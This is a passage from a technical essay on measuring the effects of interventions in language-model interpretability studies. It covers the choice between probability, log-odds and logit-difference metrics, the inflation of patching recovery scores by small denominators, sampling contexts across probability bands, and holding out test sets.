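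The effects split this way because only some of the prompts contain the answer in the subject's name. The vehicle and computer prompts mostly ask which company makes a product, and the product's name often begins with the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Prompts about the arts ask for things like a celebrity's nationality, which the name doesn't contain. The rise to about 50% was thus an average over both kinds of prompt, weighted by how many car and software names the dataset included. On a second dataset with other topics, the intervention had little effect in most of them, though only 228 prompts passed the filter.

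The effect of the intervention also depended on the wording of the prompt. It raised the share of factual answers from 6% to 50% when "Validate" replaced "Redefine", and from 2% to 31% when "Review" did. Before the intervention, the model almost always repeated the false statement with either word, so a researcher who had tested the prompts only without the intervention would have concluded that the choice of word hardly matters.

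A larger change came from turning the second sentence into a question, "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". In this format, 49.8% of GPT-2 small's answers were factual without any intervention. Strengthening the two heads raised the reported share to 94%, but that figure excludes roughly 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts, on which the model then gave neither answer. Over all the prompts, the factual share rose from 50% to 64%. The same intervention added about 40 percentage points in the original format and 14 in the question format, but these gains can't be compared directly because the model started from 5% in the first and 50% in the second.

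## How the starting probability changes the measured effect

Gains from different starting points are hard to compare because softmax turns equal pushes on a logit into very unequal changes in probability.

### The same push from three starting points

Suppose an intervention changes only the target's logit, z, and leaves every other logit alone. Write R for the sum of the exponentials of the other logits, which stays constant. The target's probability is then

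p = e^z / (e^z + R)

and its slope in z is

dp/dz = e^z · R / (e^z + R)² = p(1 − p),

because e^z / (e^z + R) is p and R / (e^z + R) is 1 − p. The slope peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5, and it is only 0.0099 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. A very small push therefore moves the probability about 25 times as far from 0.5 as from either of the other two.

For a larger push of size δ, the exact result is p′ = p·e^δ / (1 − p + p·e^δ). Adding 1 to the target's logit gives:

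| Starting probability | New probability | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | +0.017 | +0.98 | +1 |
| 0.50 | 0.731 | +0.231 | +0.38 | +1 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | +0.006 | +0.006 | +1 |

If a token's logit changes while the others stay fixed, its log-probability changes at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The log-probability therefore changes by almost as much as the logit when the token is unlikely, and hardly at all when the token is nearly certain. The log-odds change by exactly as much as the logit, whatever the starting probability.

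The measured effect also depends on whether an intervention raises or lowers the target's log-odds. Removing a helpful head might lower them by 1, which reduces a probability of 0.99 by 0.017 but a probability of 0.01 by only 0.006. On the probability scale, removing a head that supports the target therefore makes it look stronger at 0.99 than at 0.01, while amplifying it makes it look weaker.

Logit bias, which adds the same numbers to a model's logits at every step, comes close to this thought experiment. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) notes that the resulting change in a token's probability depends on the preceding text.

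Most interventions inside the model change many logits at once. For small changes, the target's probability p changes by p times the difference between the change in the target's logit and the average change across all tokens' logits, weighted by their probabilities. The effect on the target's log-odds therefore also depends on which other tokens are likely. Suppose the target is "Rome" and a head lowers the logit of "Paris" by 1 without changing any other logit. If "Paris" holds 90% of the probability that isn't on "Rome", the log-odds of "Rome" rise by 0.84. If it holds 10%, they rise by 0.07. Log-odds remove the distortion from the target's own starting probability, but they don't make a component's effect the same in every context.

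### Where real interventions move probability

Shafran and Geva (2026) worked out the general case in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. They added a direction to a model's activations and asked how much this raised the total probability, P, of a set of tokens that express some concept. For small movements, the effect is the product of three factors. Capacity is how strongly the movement changes the output overall. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), so it is small when P is near 0 or 1. Alignment is the correlation between the change in each token's logit and whether that token belongs to the concept. If only one token's logit moves, alignment is 1, and capacity and responsiveness each contribute a factor of √(p(1 − p)), which gives the slope derived above.

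The test covered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with 50 concepts and 16,000 contexts from web text. When responsiveness was in its lowest quarter and capacity and alignment were in their highest, the effect was 95% smaller than when all three were high. Low capacity alone reduced the effect by 84%. Low alignment could reverse it, so that the direction suppressed its own concept.

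These effects are changes in probability. Much of the 95% probably reflects that scale and would shrink if the effects were measured in log-odds. The reversals would remain, because when a concept's probability falls, its log-odds fall too.

In the same study, while the models' text stayed fairly fluent (a score of at least 0.8 out of 1), about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that had ranked in the top 2.5% before the intervention. Random directions gave the same pattern, which suggests that the context, rather than the direction, limits which tokens can gain. Tokens outside that group gained substantially only when the intervention was strong enough to damage fluency, most clearly in Llama and Mistral.

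The 94.5% is less surprising than it sounds, because a model usually gives nearly all of the probability to the top 2.5% of tokens to begin with, which is 2,500 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000. Still, a researcher who tests a component only where the target ranks 20,000th will probably see no visible change in the target's probability, and that alone doesn't show that the component is irrelevant.

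### What each scale hides

| Scale | What it hides | Claims it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | Pushes on a target that starts near 0 or 1 | How much more or less often the model will produce the token |
| Change in log-probability | Pushes on a target that is already likely | By what factor the token becomes more or less likely |
| Change in log-odds | Whether anyone would notice the change, and which rivals moved | How strongly a component favours the target over everything else |
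| Change in the logit difference between two tokens | Anything that moves both tokens equally, and all other tokens | How a component affects the choice between two answers |

The first three scales always agree on the direction of an effect, because all of them rise when p rises. A prevalence claim about one target that counts every nonzero effect will therefore give the same result on all three, but a claim about the average effect can depend on the scale. Suppose a component adds 1 to the target's log-odds in a context where the target starts at a probability of 0.01, and subtracts 0.5 in a context where the target starts at 0.5. The mean change in log-odds is +0.25, but the mean change in probability is −0.05. A paper that says the component supports the target on average therefore has to state which scale it used.

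The logit difference and the probability can even move in opposite directions in a single context. If an intervention lowers the logit of "Rome" by 1 and that of "Paris" by 2, the logit difference shifts towards "Rome" by 1, but "Rome" may have become less likely.

The main weakness of log-odds is at very low probabilities. A rise from one in a hundred million to one in a million adds 4.6 to the log-odds, but the model still almost never produces the token. The starting and final probabilities are therefore worth reporting next to each change in log-odds. At very high probabilities, rounding can make the log-odds infinite, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds 0.99999999 to 1. Computing the log-odds directly from the logits, as z minus the logarithm of R, avoids this.

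Some claims are about a set of tokens, such as all the two-digit numbers above 32 in the greater-than task. *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores that task by adding up the probabilities of the acceptable numbers and subtracting the total probability of the others. One could also use the log-odds of the acceptable numbers' total probability.

Papers define "log odds" in different ways. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses it for the logit difference between two answers. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses a "log-odds ratio" that compares one token's probability across two inputs, without the 1 − p term. Neither is interchangeable with the log odds used here.

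### The published advice on metrics

Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring effects with the logit difference and generally advise against using probability. Their clearest evidence comes from the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, where two attention heads are known to make the correct name less likely. They corrupted each prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", then restored one head at a time from the clean run. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

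In the corrupted runs, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. The cutoff for a negative head was −0.027, so the probability metric missed one of the two known negative heads, which scored −0.022. The logit difference detected both. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the answer's probability fell to 0.0005 and the probability metric missed both heads. A researcher who uses probability to test whether a component lowers the target therefore needs contexts where the target's starting probability is high enough for a drop to be measurable.

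The choice of metric can also change where an effect seems to be. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The total effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the prompts with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect when measured by logit difference.

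Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, but not to a probability, because components' outputs add up. Adding 2 to a logit raises a probability of 0.0016 by 1 percentage point, but a probability of 0.5 by 38. In their example from GPT-2 medium, a modest increase in logit difference around layer 17 appears as a sudden jump in probability, while the rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15. Someone who looked at only one of these curves could easily name the wrong layer as the decisive one.

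They admit that the additive picture is approximate, because the model rescales the sum before computing logits and some components respond to what is already in it. They recommend computing several metrics, which takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree. Neither paper includes the log-odds of a single token among the metrics it compares. Using log-odds for claims about one target against all other tokens is a proposal based on the arithmetic above.

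Later work has qualified this advice but not overturned it. Tanyel and Ayvaz still measure effects in logit differences and cite both papers. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several metrics and chose an average logit difference, partly because the probability-based scores were compressed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), however, scores its interventions by the difference between two probabilities.

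A logit difference doesn't show whether both answers are unlikely. If "Rome" has a probability of 0.0002 and "Paris" 0.00001, their logit difference is about 3, roughly the same as if the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05. *Beyond Patching* therefore also reports the probability difference for tasks where logits could mislead. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat" in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-8B. They counted a patch as having flipped the answer only if "dog" and "cat" together kept a probability of at least 0.30.

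A larger logit difference also isn't always stronger evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied methods that learn which direction in the activations to patch. Replacing the whole final state of one run with another run's must give exactly that other run's output. But in Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a movie-review task, patching one learned direction within that state moved the logit difference three times as far as replacing the whole state. To a first approximation, the effects of separate directions add up to the effect of the whole state, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has an opposite effect. Training that rewards a larger effect finds such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

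### Dividing by a small gap

Many patching studies, including that of Zhang and Nanda, report effects as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

A recovery of 0% means the patch did nothing, and 100% means it restored the clean score. This measure is useful if the gaps between clean and corrupted scores are large and similar across contexts. Suppose a patch raises the score by 0.4 in each of two contexts. If the gap is 4.0 in the first and 0.1 in the second, recovery is 10% in the first and 400% in the second. The average is 205%, and nearly all of it comes from the context where the corruption hardly changed the score. If the second gap were −0.1, recovery there would be −400%, even though the patch raised the score by the same amount.

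Small denominators cause the extreme faithfulness scores in circuit studies, and researchers have found several ways around them. One is to exclude the affected cases. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) did this on one task and kept 229 of 256 pairs. This is reasonable, but the claim then covers only pairs where the corruption made a real difference.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) takes the absolute value of the gap, which prevents the change of sign. But it replaces the gap with 1 only when the gap is exactly zero, so a gap of 0.1 would still produce 400%. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) instead measures whether the patched model still ranks the right text above the wrong one. A small gap can't inflate that score, but the score doesn't show how large the effect is. The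 gaps in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) average 10 to 13 logits, so the problem should matter much less there, unless a few of the gaps are far below average.

Tanyel and Ayvaz divide the mean effect by the mean gap, which seems the best choice for a pooled figure. In the example with gaps of 4.0 and 0.1, this gives 0.4 / 2.05, or about 20%. For individual contexts, the raw change in log-odds is safer to report because it needs no denominator.

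### Damage that looks like support

Removing a component may make the model worse at prediction in general. A damaged model may spread its probability more evenly, shifting it from likely tokens to unlikely ones. In the earlier toy vocabulary, damage that halves every logit changes the probabilities of "Rome", "Italy" and "the" from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The log-odds of "Rome" fall by 0.66 and those of "the" rise by 0.84, even though the damage isn't specific to either word.

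A researcher who tests only contexts where "Rome" is likely would see the log-odds of "Rome" fall every time and might conclude that the component supports "Rome". Using log-odds instead of probability doesn't prevent this mistake, because flattening the output distribution changes the log-odds too.

This is a hypothesis to check in each study, since it is unclear how often removing a single head has this effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about a version of this effect. A corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that indiscriminately damages the model lowers that probability and improves the logit difference. They suggest checking the two answers separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this by reporting each answer's log-probability along with the logit difference.

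Damage can also push the output towards something other than an even spread. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron in Pythia 410M that, when more active, pushes the output towards how often each token appears in general text. Disturbing such a neuron could raise the probability of a common word like "the" and lower that of a rare one, even if both started out unlikely. Some interventions make the output more concentrated. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) reports that steering models towards particular languages lowered entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, by an average of 0.19.

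The usual check is a random-component control. The researcher removes other heads, chosen at random from the same layer or nearby layers, and measures the target's log-odds in the same contexts. If those removals also make "Rome" less likely where it was likely and more likely where it was unlikely, the pattern is probably general damage. The evidence for H is then the part of its effect that exceeds the controls' effect at the same starting probability. If H were no different from 19 random control heads, it would have the largest effect only one time in 20. The controls need contexts with both low and high starting probabilities, because flattening changes the log-odds in opposite directions in the two.

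Such controls can support a claim or undermine it. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), disabling one type of attention weight in the first 13 layers of Gemma-3-1B-IT cut the average length of replies from 27.4 to 2.9, while disabling the same number of random weights left it at 27.3. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), by contrast, removing random layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B damaged its predictions more, on average, than removing the targeted ones. The results of removing six random layers varied widely because some draws included critical early layers. Controls should therefore come from a similar depth in the model to the targeted components, and a study needs more than one or two.

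Controls should disturb the model about as much as the component under study does. Thavarasa and Sukumar compared a learned direction with a random one of the same length, and found that the learned direction recovered 0.67 of the difference between two answers while the random one recovered 0.03. This is good evidence that the size of the change alone doesn't explain the result, but directions of the same length can disturb the model by different amounts. Shafran and Geva found that directions built from examples of a concept had 90% more capacity than random ones of the same length, so a random direction may do too little damage to be a fair comparison. *Neural FOXP2* tunes its controls until they match the intervention in entropy change or in KL divergence from the original output.

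Another check, proposed here, needs no extra runs. For each context, the researcher picks several unrelated tokens whose starting probabilities are close to the target's and compares their changes in log-odds with the target's under the same intervention. No other token in the same context can match a target that starts above 0.5, so the comparison tokens must then come from other contexts. If "Rome" starts at a probability of 0.3 and removing H lowers its log-odds by 0.7, but does the same to other tokens that start near 0.3, then H has no special connection with "Rome".

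## Drawing contexts from the whole probability range

An effect can look very different at different starting probabilities, so the contexts should cover a wide range of these probabilities unless the claim is deliberately narrower. The procedure below is a proposal, though several of its steps have precedents in recent studies.

### Building the pool

The researcher first writes down exactly which tokens count as the target. Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat "Rome" with and without a leading space as two different tokens. If the claim names only the form with the space, Rome will seem very unlikely after a context that already ends in a space, simply because of the spacing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) avoids this problem when it measures whether a model judges a statement true or false. It reads each verdict from a set of forms with different capitals and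 spacing, keeping only those that the tokenizer encodes as one token. For "Rome", one can add up the probabilities of the listed forms and use the total as p. A longer name may have no single-token form. The target is then the name's first token, which may also begin other words, and the researcher should state this in the claim.

Next, the researcher runs the unmodified model over a large collection of text of the kind the claim covers. One run over a 1,000-token passage gives 1,000 predictions, one after each token, so collecting many contexts takes little compute. If the claim covers a template, the contexts to draw from are all the filled-in versions of it.

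At each position, the researcher records the target's starting probability, its rank among all tokens, the entropy of the prediction and the source document. Rank and entropy are needed because "Rome" at 0.3 may be the most likely of many candidates or second to "Paris" at 0.65. The researcher also keeps positions where the text continues with a word other than the target, because the claim is about what the model predicts.

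### Five bands

The proposed bands run from 0.001 to 0.99. Their edges look uneven, but in log-odds each band is between 2.2 and 2.4 wide.

| Starting probability | Log-odds | Most positions possible in 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | −6.9 to −4.6 | 200,000 |
| 0.01–0.1 | −4.6 to −2.2 | 20,000 |
| 0.1–0.5 | −2.2 to 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.5–0.9 | 0 to 2.2 | 400 |
| 0.9–0.99 | 2.2 to 4.6 | 222 |

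The last column is for an invented target that makes up one token in 50,000 of the text. The average probability a model gives a token roughly matches how often the token occurs, at least in text like its training data, so the probabilities for this target add up to about 200 over 10 million positions. Each position in the top band contributes at least 0.9 to that sum, so the band can hold at most 222. It will usually hold far fewer, because positions in the other bands also contribute to the sum. If the top band accounts for a tenth of the sum, it holds about 21 positions, and a researcher who wants 50 needs a pool of about 24 million tokens.

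The bands leave out both ends of the probability range. In this example, the model gives the target a probability below 0.001 at no fewer than 98% of positions, so a claim about all text needs a band for those too. A model may also give the answer to a familiar question a probability above 0.99, and a claim about such answers needs a band there.

### Drawing the contexts

The researcher draws the same number of contexts from each band, taking at most one from any document, and publishes the random seed so that others can repeat the draw. Ten positions from an article about the Vatican share a subject, a style and most of their preceding text, so they provide much less evidence about text in general than ten positions from ten articles. Sentences from one template raise the same problem. Filling the scarcest band first is easiest. If a band still runs short, it is more honest to report the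 shortfall than to fill the gap with invented sentences.

As a side effect, a position in a document with forty candidates is less likely to be selected than the only candidate in another document, so the researcher should record how many candidates each document had.

Drawing equal numbers of contexts from each band lets the researcher compare the bands, but it misrepresents the pool, where the lowest band may be a thousand times larger than the highest. The researcher therefore records each band's share of the pool to weight the results back to the population later. Equal draws are also inefficient if the claim is only about one average over all text, because many of the contexts come from bands that hardly affect that average.

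In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) set a good precedent for oversampling rare contexts. They examined whether circuits for the John and Mary task reproduce the mistakes that GPT-2 small makes. The model made mistakes on 884 of 100,000 prompts. They kept all 884, added 10,000 of the prompts that the model got right, and weighted the results to correct for the oversampling. A plain random sample of the same size would have contained only about 96 mistakes.

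### Random text, hand-written prompts and small edits

Random sampling from text is simpler, and its average needs no weighting. It is the right choice for a claim such as "removing H makes the model worse at predicting English", but it is nearly useless for a claim about one uncommon token. Of 1,000 random positions, at most about 20 would give the invented target a probability of 0.001 or more, and most likely none would give it more than 0.1. The average effect would then describe only positions where the target was unlikely.

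A researcher who writes prompts by hand knows what each one means, can keep the grammar simple, and can write a matching source prompt for patching, which is hard to find for a sentence from a web page. But people tend to write prompts with an obvious answer. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) chose such prompts on purpose in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at any position, which made the neurons easier to interpret. They then looked for small groups of neurons that could reproduce single predictions, such as "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to".

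The researchers used 16 prompts, and the model gave the target a probability between 81.5% and 99.9% on each. On 15 of them, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95% of the target's probability when it ran without the other neurons. The median circuit had 12 neurons. They conclude that compact circuits are a stable property of the model across this range of probabilities.

Five of the prompts fall in the upper part of the 0.5–0.9 band, six in 0.9–0.99 and five above 0.99. None has a target to which the model gives a low but not negligible probability, so the study doesn't show whether such predictions also have small circuits. Each prompt has a different target, which suits a claim about the model's predictions in general, but any finding about "eat" in particular rests on one context.

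The high starting probabilities also affect how one reads the removals. When the researchers removed a ten-neuron circuit for "read", the target kept 60% of its probability. When they removed a three-neuron circuit for "mirror", the target kept 90%. They take both results as signs that other pathways support the same word. "Mirror" lost a smaller share of its probability but fell further in log-odds, by more than 4 from a start of 99.9%, compared with about 2 for "read" from a start of 88.8%. A sample with more moderate starting probabilities would have made such comparisons easier on either scale.

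A third option is to edit one sentence so that the target becomes more or less likely, for example by comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Colosseum, which I have never visited, is in". Most of the sentence stays the same, so fewer things can explain a difference in the effect. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tested a small model, Pythia-410M, on sequences of symbols that ended in filler. Lengthening the filler from 0 to 100 tokens reduced the contrast in the model's output by 22%, from 1.95 to 1.52, but one of the scores for the intervention fell by only 4%. The output could therefore change a fair amount while the measured mechanism stayed much the same.

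Ten such edits of a sentence about the Colosseum count for much less than ten separate contexts, because they are all still about the Colosseum. Even a tiny edit can also change more than one thing. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option, and asked whether the model's explanation of its answer drew on that hint. The paired prompts differed only in the letter of the option the expert named. But the answer to be explained stayed the same, so an expert who had agreed with it now disagreed. Eftekharizadeh notes that the design can't separate the effect of the new letter from the effect of the disagreement.

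Zhang and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They wanted to know why GPT-2 small sometimes chose the wrong name, and suspected that the object one person gives the other was responsible. They took prompts such as "gave a bone to", changed the object to "snack", and patched the information about the new object into a circuit while it ran on the original prompt. This restored the right name on 107 of 137 prompts. The object clearly matters on those prompts, but the edit doesn't show which property of a bone causes the wrong choice.

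Banded sampling works best as the main method, with hand-written prompts for exploring and edits for following up a difference between bands. Its weakness is that the researcher doesn't control what natural text contains. A web page may include several reasons to expect "Rome".

### The case for a narrower range

Some claims don't need all five bands. If a claim is about how the model recalls where landmarks are, and the model has never learned where some obscure temple stands, there is no recall to explain, and including the temple only dilutes the result. Many studies therefore keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, which is legitimate as long as the claim is explicitly limited to those prompts.

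There is also a practical reason to use the whole range, since a measurement may already be at the end of its scale and unable to move further. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a question with the answer it had given earlier, and asked it to choose one of ten confidence labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They corrupted the answer by replacing its token embeddings, the vectors with which the model starts, with averages from other questions, and the model's stated confidence dropped to the lowest label. They then restored the original activations at one position to see whether the confidence came back.

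The researchers ran this experiment on 200 questions, choosing only those on which the model had been confident, because low confidence has little room to fall. Restoring the line break straight after the answer brought back part of the confidence, most strongly at layer 25. Restoring the last token of the prompt brought back nearly all of it, but only in later layers. Restoring the token after the line break did nothing. They conclude that the model assesses its answer early, stores the assessment at the line break and retrieves it when asked.

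This experiment alone can't show whether restoring the line break brings back a stored level of confidence or merely repairs some of the damage, which would raise confidence whatever its original level. On confident questions, confidence should rise in either case. Unconfident questions could distinguish the two, because confidence should stay low in the first case and rise in the second, but the experiment excluded them.

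Kumaran and colleagues filled the gap with another experiment. They took the activations at the line break in one question and put them into another, in all four combinations of high and low confidence. Activations from low-confidence questions lowered the model's confidence on high-confidence ones, and the reverse swap raised it. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between two questions of the same kind. They also matched the questions for length. They found only 221 low-confidence questions, so they reused some to reach 400.

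In a second model, Magistral Small, the swaps worked mainly in one direction, with activations from confident questions raising confidence on unconfident ones. A study that changed only confident questions would have missed most of this effect. The floor makes a drop in confidence hard to detect on unconfident questions, but it doesn't prevent a rise.

### What correct answers leave out

Testing an explanation only on prompts the model gets right can make it look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues measured how often circuits made the same choice as the full model, separately for prompts the model got right and wrong. On the John and Mary task, with mean ablation outside the circuit, four circuits for GPT-2 small matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its mistakes. The original hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only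 15.2% of the mistakes. Its overall agreement with the model was still about 98.8%, because mistakes make up less than 1% of the pool.

Circuits may match the model less often on its mistakes because those mistakes are close calls. If the model barely prefers the wrong name, a small discrepancy in the circuit is enough to change the choice. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with correct answers that were equally close. For one circuit in Llama-3.1 8B on science questions, closeness accounted for the gap. The circuit matched 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of mistakes, but only 46.7% of the correct answers that were as close as the mistakes. On the John and Mary task, however, a gap remained for every circuit they compared.

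The hand-built circuit was missing part of the model's mechanism. Restoring 63 combinations of attention head and position raised its agreement on mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1% in a fresh set of 26,000 prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on mistakes to at most 41.3%. Someone studying only correct answers would have had no reason to look for those heads, even though they help decide which name the model picks.

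A split into right and wrong answers isn't a substitute for probability bands. A mistake on this task means the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary", but "Mary" could still have a probability of 0.4. The scoring also considered only the two names, so it doesn't distinguish prompts where one of them was likely from prompts where neither was. And some tasks have too few mistakes to study. Zhang and colleagues dropped two tasks because the models made only seven mistakes on one and five on the other.

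More generally, samples of confident predictions can mislead because the effects of components add up. Suppose two heads each raise or lower the target's log-odds by 1, independently and equally often. Neither favours the target on average. In a quarter of contexts both heads raise the log-odds, and these contexts have the highest starting probability. A researcher who samples only these contexts will find that the first head raises the target's log-odds every time, and could easily report that this is its function. In the contexts with the lowest starting probability, the same head always lowers the target's log-odds.

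Real models have far more than two components, so the bias for any one of them will usually be much smaller. But the bias has the same direction for every component whose contribution varies, and drawing more contexts from the same band won't remove it. It may partly explain Wu and colleagues' finding that important edges contribute more on prompts where the behaviour is strong.

The claim should therefore determine the range. "H helps the model when it names the right city" needs contexts where the model names the right city, so a researcher can keep only those of the five bands in which that city is the top choice. "H raises the probability of 'Rome'" has no such condition and needs the whole range. A researcher who sampled only contexts where the model was right can't report it. A claim about why the model gets landmarks wrong needs contexts where it makes those errors.

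Choosing contexts by their starting probability is much safer than choosing them by the intervention's effect, because the starting probability is fixed before anyone intervenes. Dropping contexts where the intervention didn't work makes any component look reliable.

### Bands differ in more than probability

An effect that is large in the top band and small in the bottom one does not necessarily depend on the starting probability, because contexts in different bands differ in many other ways. For example, "Rome" is often very likely because the text has already mentioned it or because it ends a stock phrase, while it is often fairly unlikely because the sentence could name many different cities.

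Suppose head H copies words from earlier in the text. If the text has mentioned Rome, the head adds 1 to the log-odds of "Rome"; otherwise it adds nothing. If 80% of the contexts in the top band mention Rome but only 10% of those in the bottom band do, the head's average effect is 0.8 in the top band and 0.1 in the bottom band. The starting probability doesn't cause this difference, which disappears once the researcher separates the contexts that mention Rome from those that don't.

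The problem gets worse if a claim covers many targets, because the bands will then contain different kinds of word. Very likely tokens include many punctuation marks and word endings, while names and other rare words are often hard to predict. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, give a striking example of what a difference in targets can do. They examined a common type of experiment in which researchers disturb the early or late layers of a model and compare the damage on two kinds of text. Here the texts were solutions to school maths problems and Wikipedia articles. The result is a difference of differences:

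(early damage on maths − early damage on Wikipedia) − (late damage on maths − late damage on Wikipedia)

Li and colleagues disturbed the first or last third of a model's layers by moving their outputs 20% of the way towards an average. They measured damage as the drop in the model's accuracy on the token three positions ahead. A positive result seems to show that early layers matter especially for maths. The pooled result was positive in all five models they audited, and they then split it by the kind of target in three of them.

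| Model | All targets | Whitespace only | Without whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.025 | +0.518 | −0.025 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.043 | +0.822 | −0.033 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.042 | +0.716 | −0.013 |

The positive result came entirely from whitespace, mostly the blank spaces that the tokenizers put before numbers. Whitespace made up 8% to 10% of the targets in the maths solutions and less than 3% in Wikipedia. Without the whitespace targets, the result was negative in every model. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a single space at 70% to 91% of positions in the maths text, whatever the right token was, so their accuracy on whitespace there rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. This apparent improvement from damaging the late layers had nothing to do with mathematical reasoning.

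This also shows why repeating an experiment isn't enough. The result held across models because the maths text contained more whitespace regardless of the model. More samples from the same two collections would have made the mistaken conclusion look more certain.

In a second case from the same study, the confounder is close to the starting probability itself. For ordinary next-token prediction with a different disturbance, content words also gave a small positive result in five models, from +0.0086 to +0.0148. But the undisturbed models already predicted more of the content words in the maths text correctly. Accuracy can fall only where the model was right to begin with, so it had more room to fall in that text. Li and colleagues separated the words that the undisturbed model predicted correctly from those it didn't, and gave the two groups the same weights in both texts. The results then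 lay between −0.0028 and +0.0031, and every confidence interval included zero. In Llama, a positive effect remained among the correctly predicted words, so the difference in initial accuracy did not explain the whole effect.

Keeping the target fixed is useful because it avoids differences in the target's type and frequency, but the contexts still differ from one another. The researcher can label each context for a few likely confounders, such as the preceding word, the length of the context and whether the target has already occurred. They can then draw equal numbers of contexts for each combination of band and label, or pair contexts from different bands that share their labels. Both methods need a larger pool, and some combinations may be very rare. For example, there may be almost no contexts that make "Rome" 95% likely without mentioning Italy, the Pope or an emperor.

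If the effect still differs between bands after this, it may depend on something nobody labelled. The difference supports only the claim that the effect was larger in contexts where the target was more likely. Claiming that it was larger *because* the target was more likely requires an edit that changes the probability and as little else as possible.

### Keeping some contexts unseen

Even with the population fixed in advance, a researcher can fit the rest of the claim to the contexts already examined. Setting some contexts aside before looking, as is normal in machine learning, helps prevent this. Eftekharizadeh describes a strict version. He sorted the questions into three groups using a hash, a fixed formula that turns each question's identifier into an apparently random number. The development group was for building and repairing the measurements, and the selection group was for settling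 the remaining choices. He ran the final analysis on the test group once for each model, under rules he had already written down.

Those rules included how to choose the layer at which to intervene. He chose the layer where the hint was easiest to read from the activations, without looking at the effect of intervening there. Picking the layer with the largest effect and then reporting a large effect there would have shown very little. An early version of the main measurement failed during development, and he replaced it. He could do this because he had not yet opened the test group. A failure on the test group would not have justified a replacement.

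In one model, the direction the method learned produced the largest effect in the study and clearly beat a random direction. But directions learned from scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided beforehand that this share must be reliably below 50%, so the result failed. With a limit chosen afterwards, it might well have passed. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure, but the intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts. He reported the pass together with this problem instead of rewriting the rule.

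Contexts from a text pool should be split by document before any are drawn from the bands. Otherwise one paragraph of an article may end up in development and the next in the test. Splitting by a hash of the document's identifier keeps each document in the same group when the pool grows. Near-copies of an article under different names can still end up in different groups, so it is worth removing duplicates first. In a patching study, the source prompts need the same treatment. Zhang and colleagues kept their source prompts separate, as well as the prompts they used for finding, checking and testing circuits.

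The researcher can then explore the development contexts freely, look at individual failures, and change the claim, the component or the intervention. Before opening the test contexts, they write down the target's token forms, the pool and its filters, the bands and the number of contexts in each, the seed, the intervention, the score, the smallest effect that counts, and the reasons for excluding a context. Publishing this list with a date lets others check that nothing changed later.

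Test contexts from the same pool show only whether the result holds for more text of that kind. If the pool is English Wikipedia, a head that works only in encyclopedia prose will still pass the test on held-out articles. A claim about English in general needs a pool that also contains other kinds of English.

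## Reporting each context and the pooled result

Running the intervention on the test contexts gives one effect per context. Readers need these individual effects as well as the average so that they can recompute the result for another population and see how the effect varies between contexts. The format below is a proposal, though other fields have established rules for parts of it.

### One row per context

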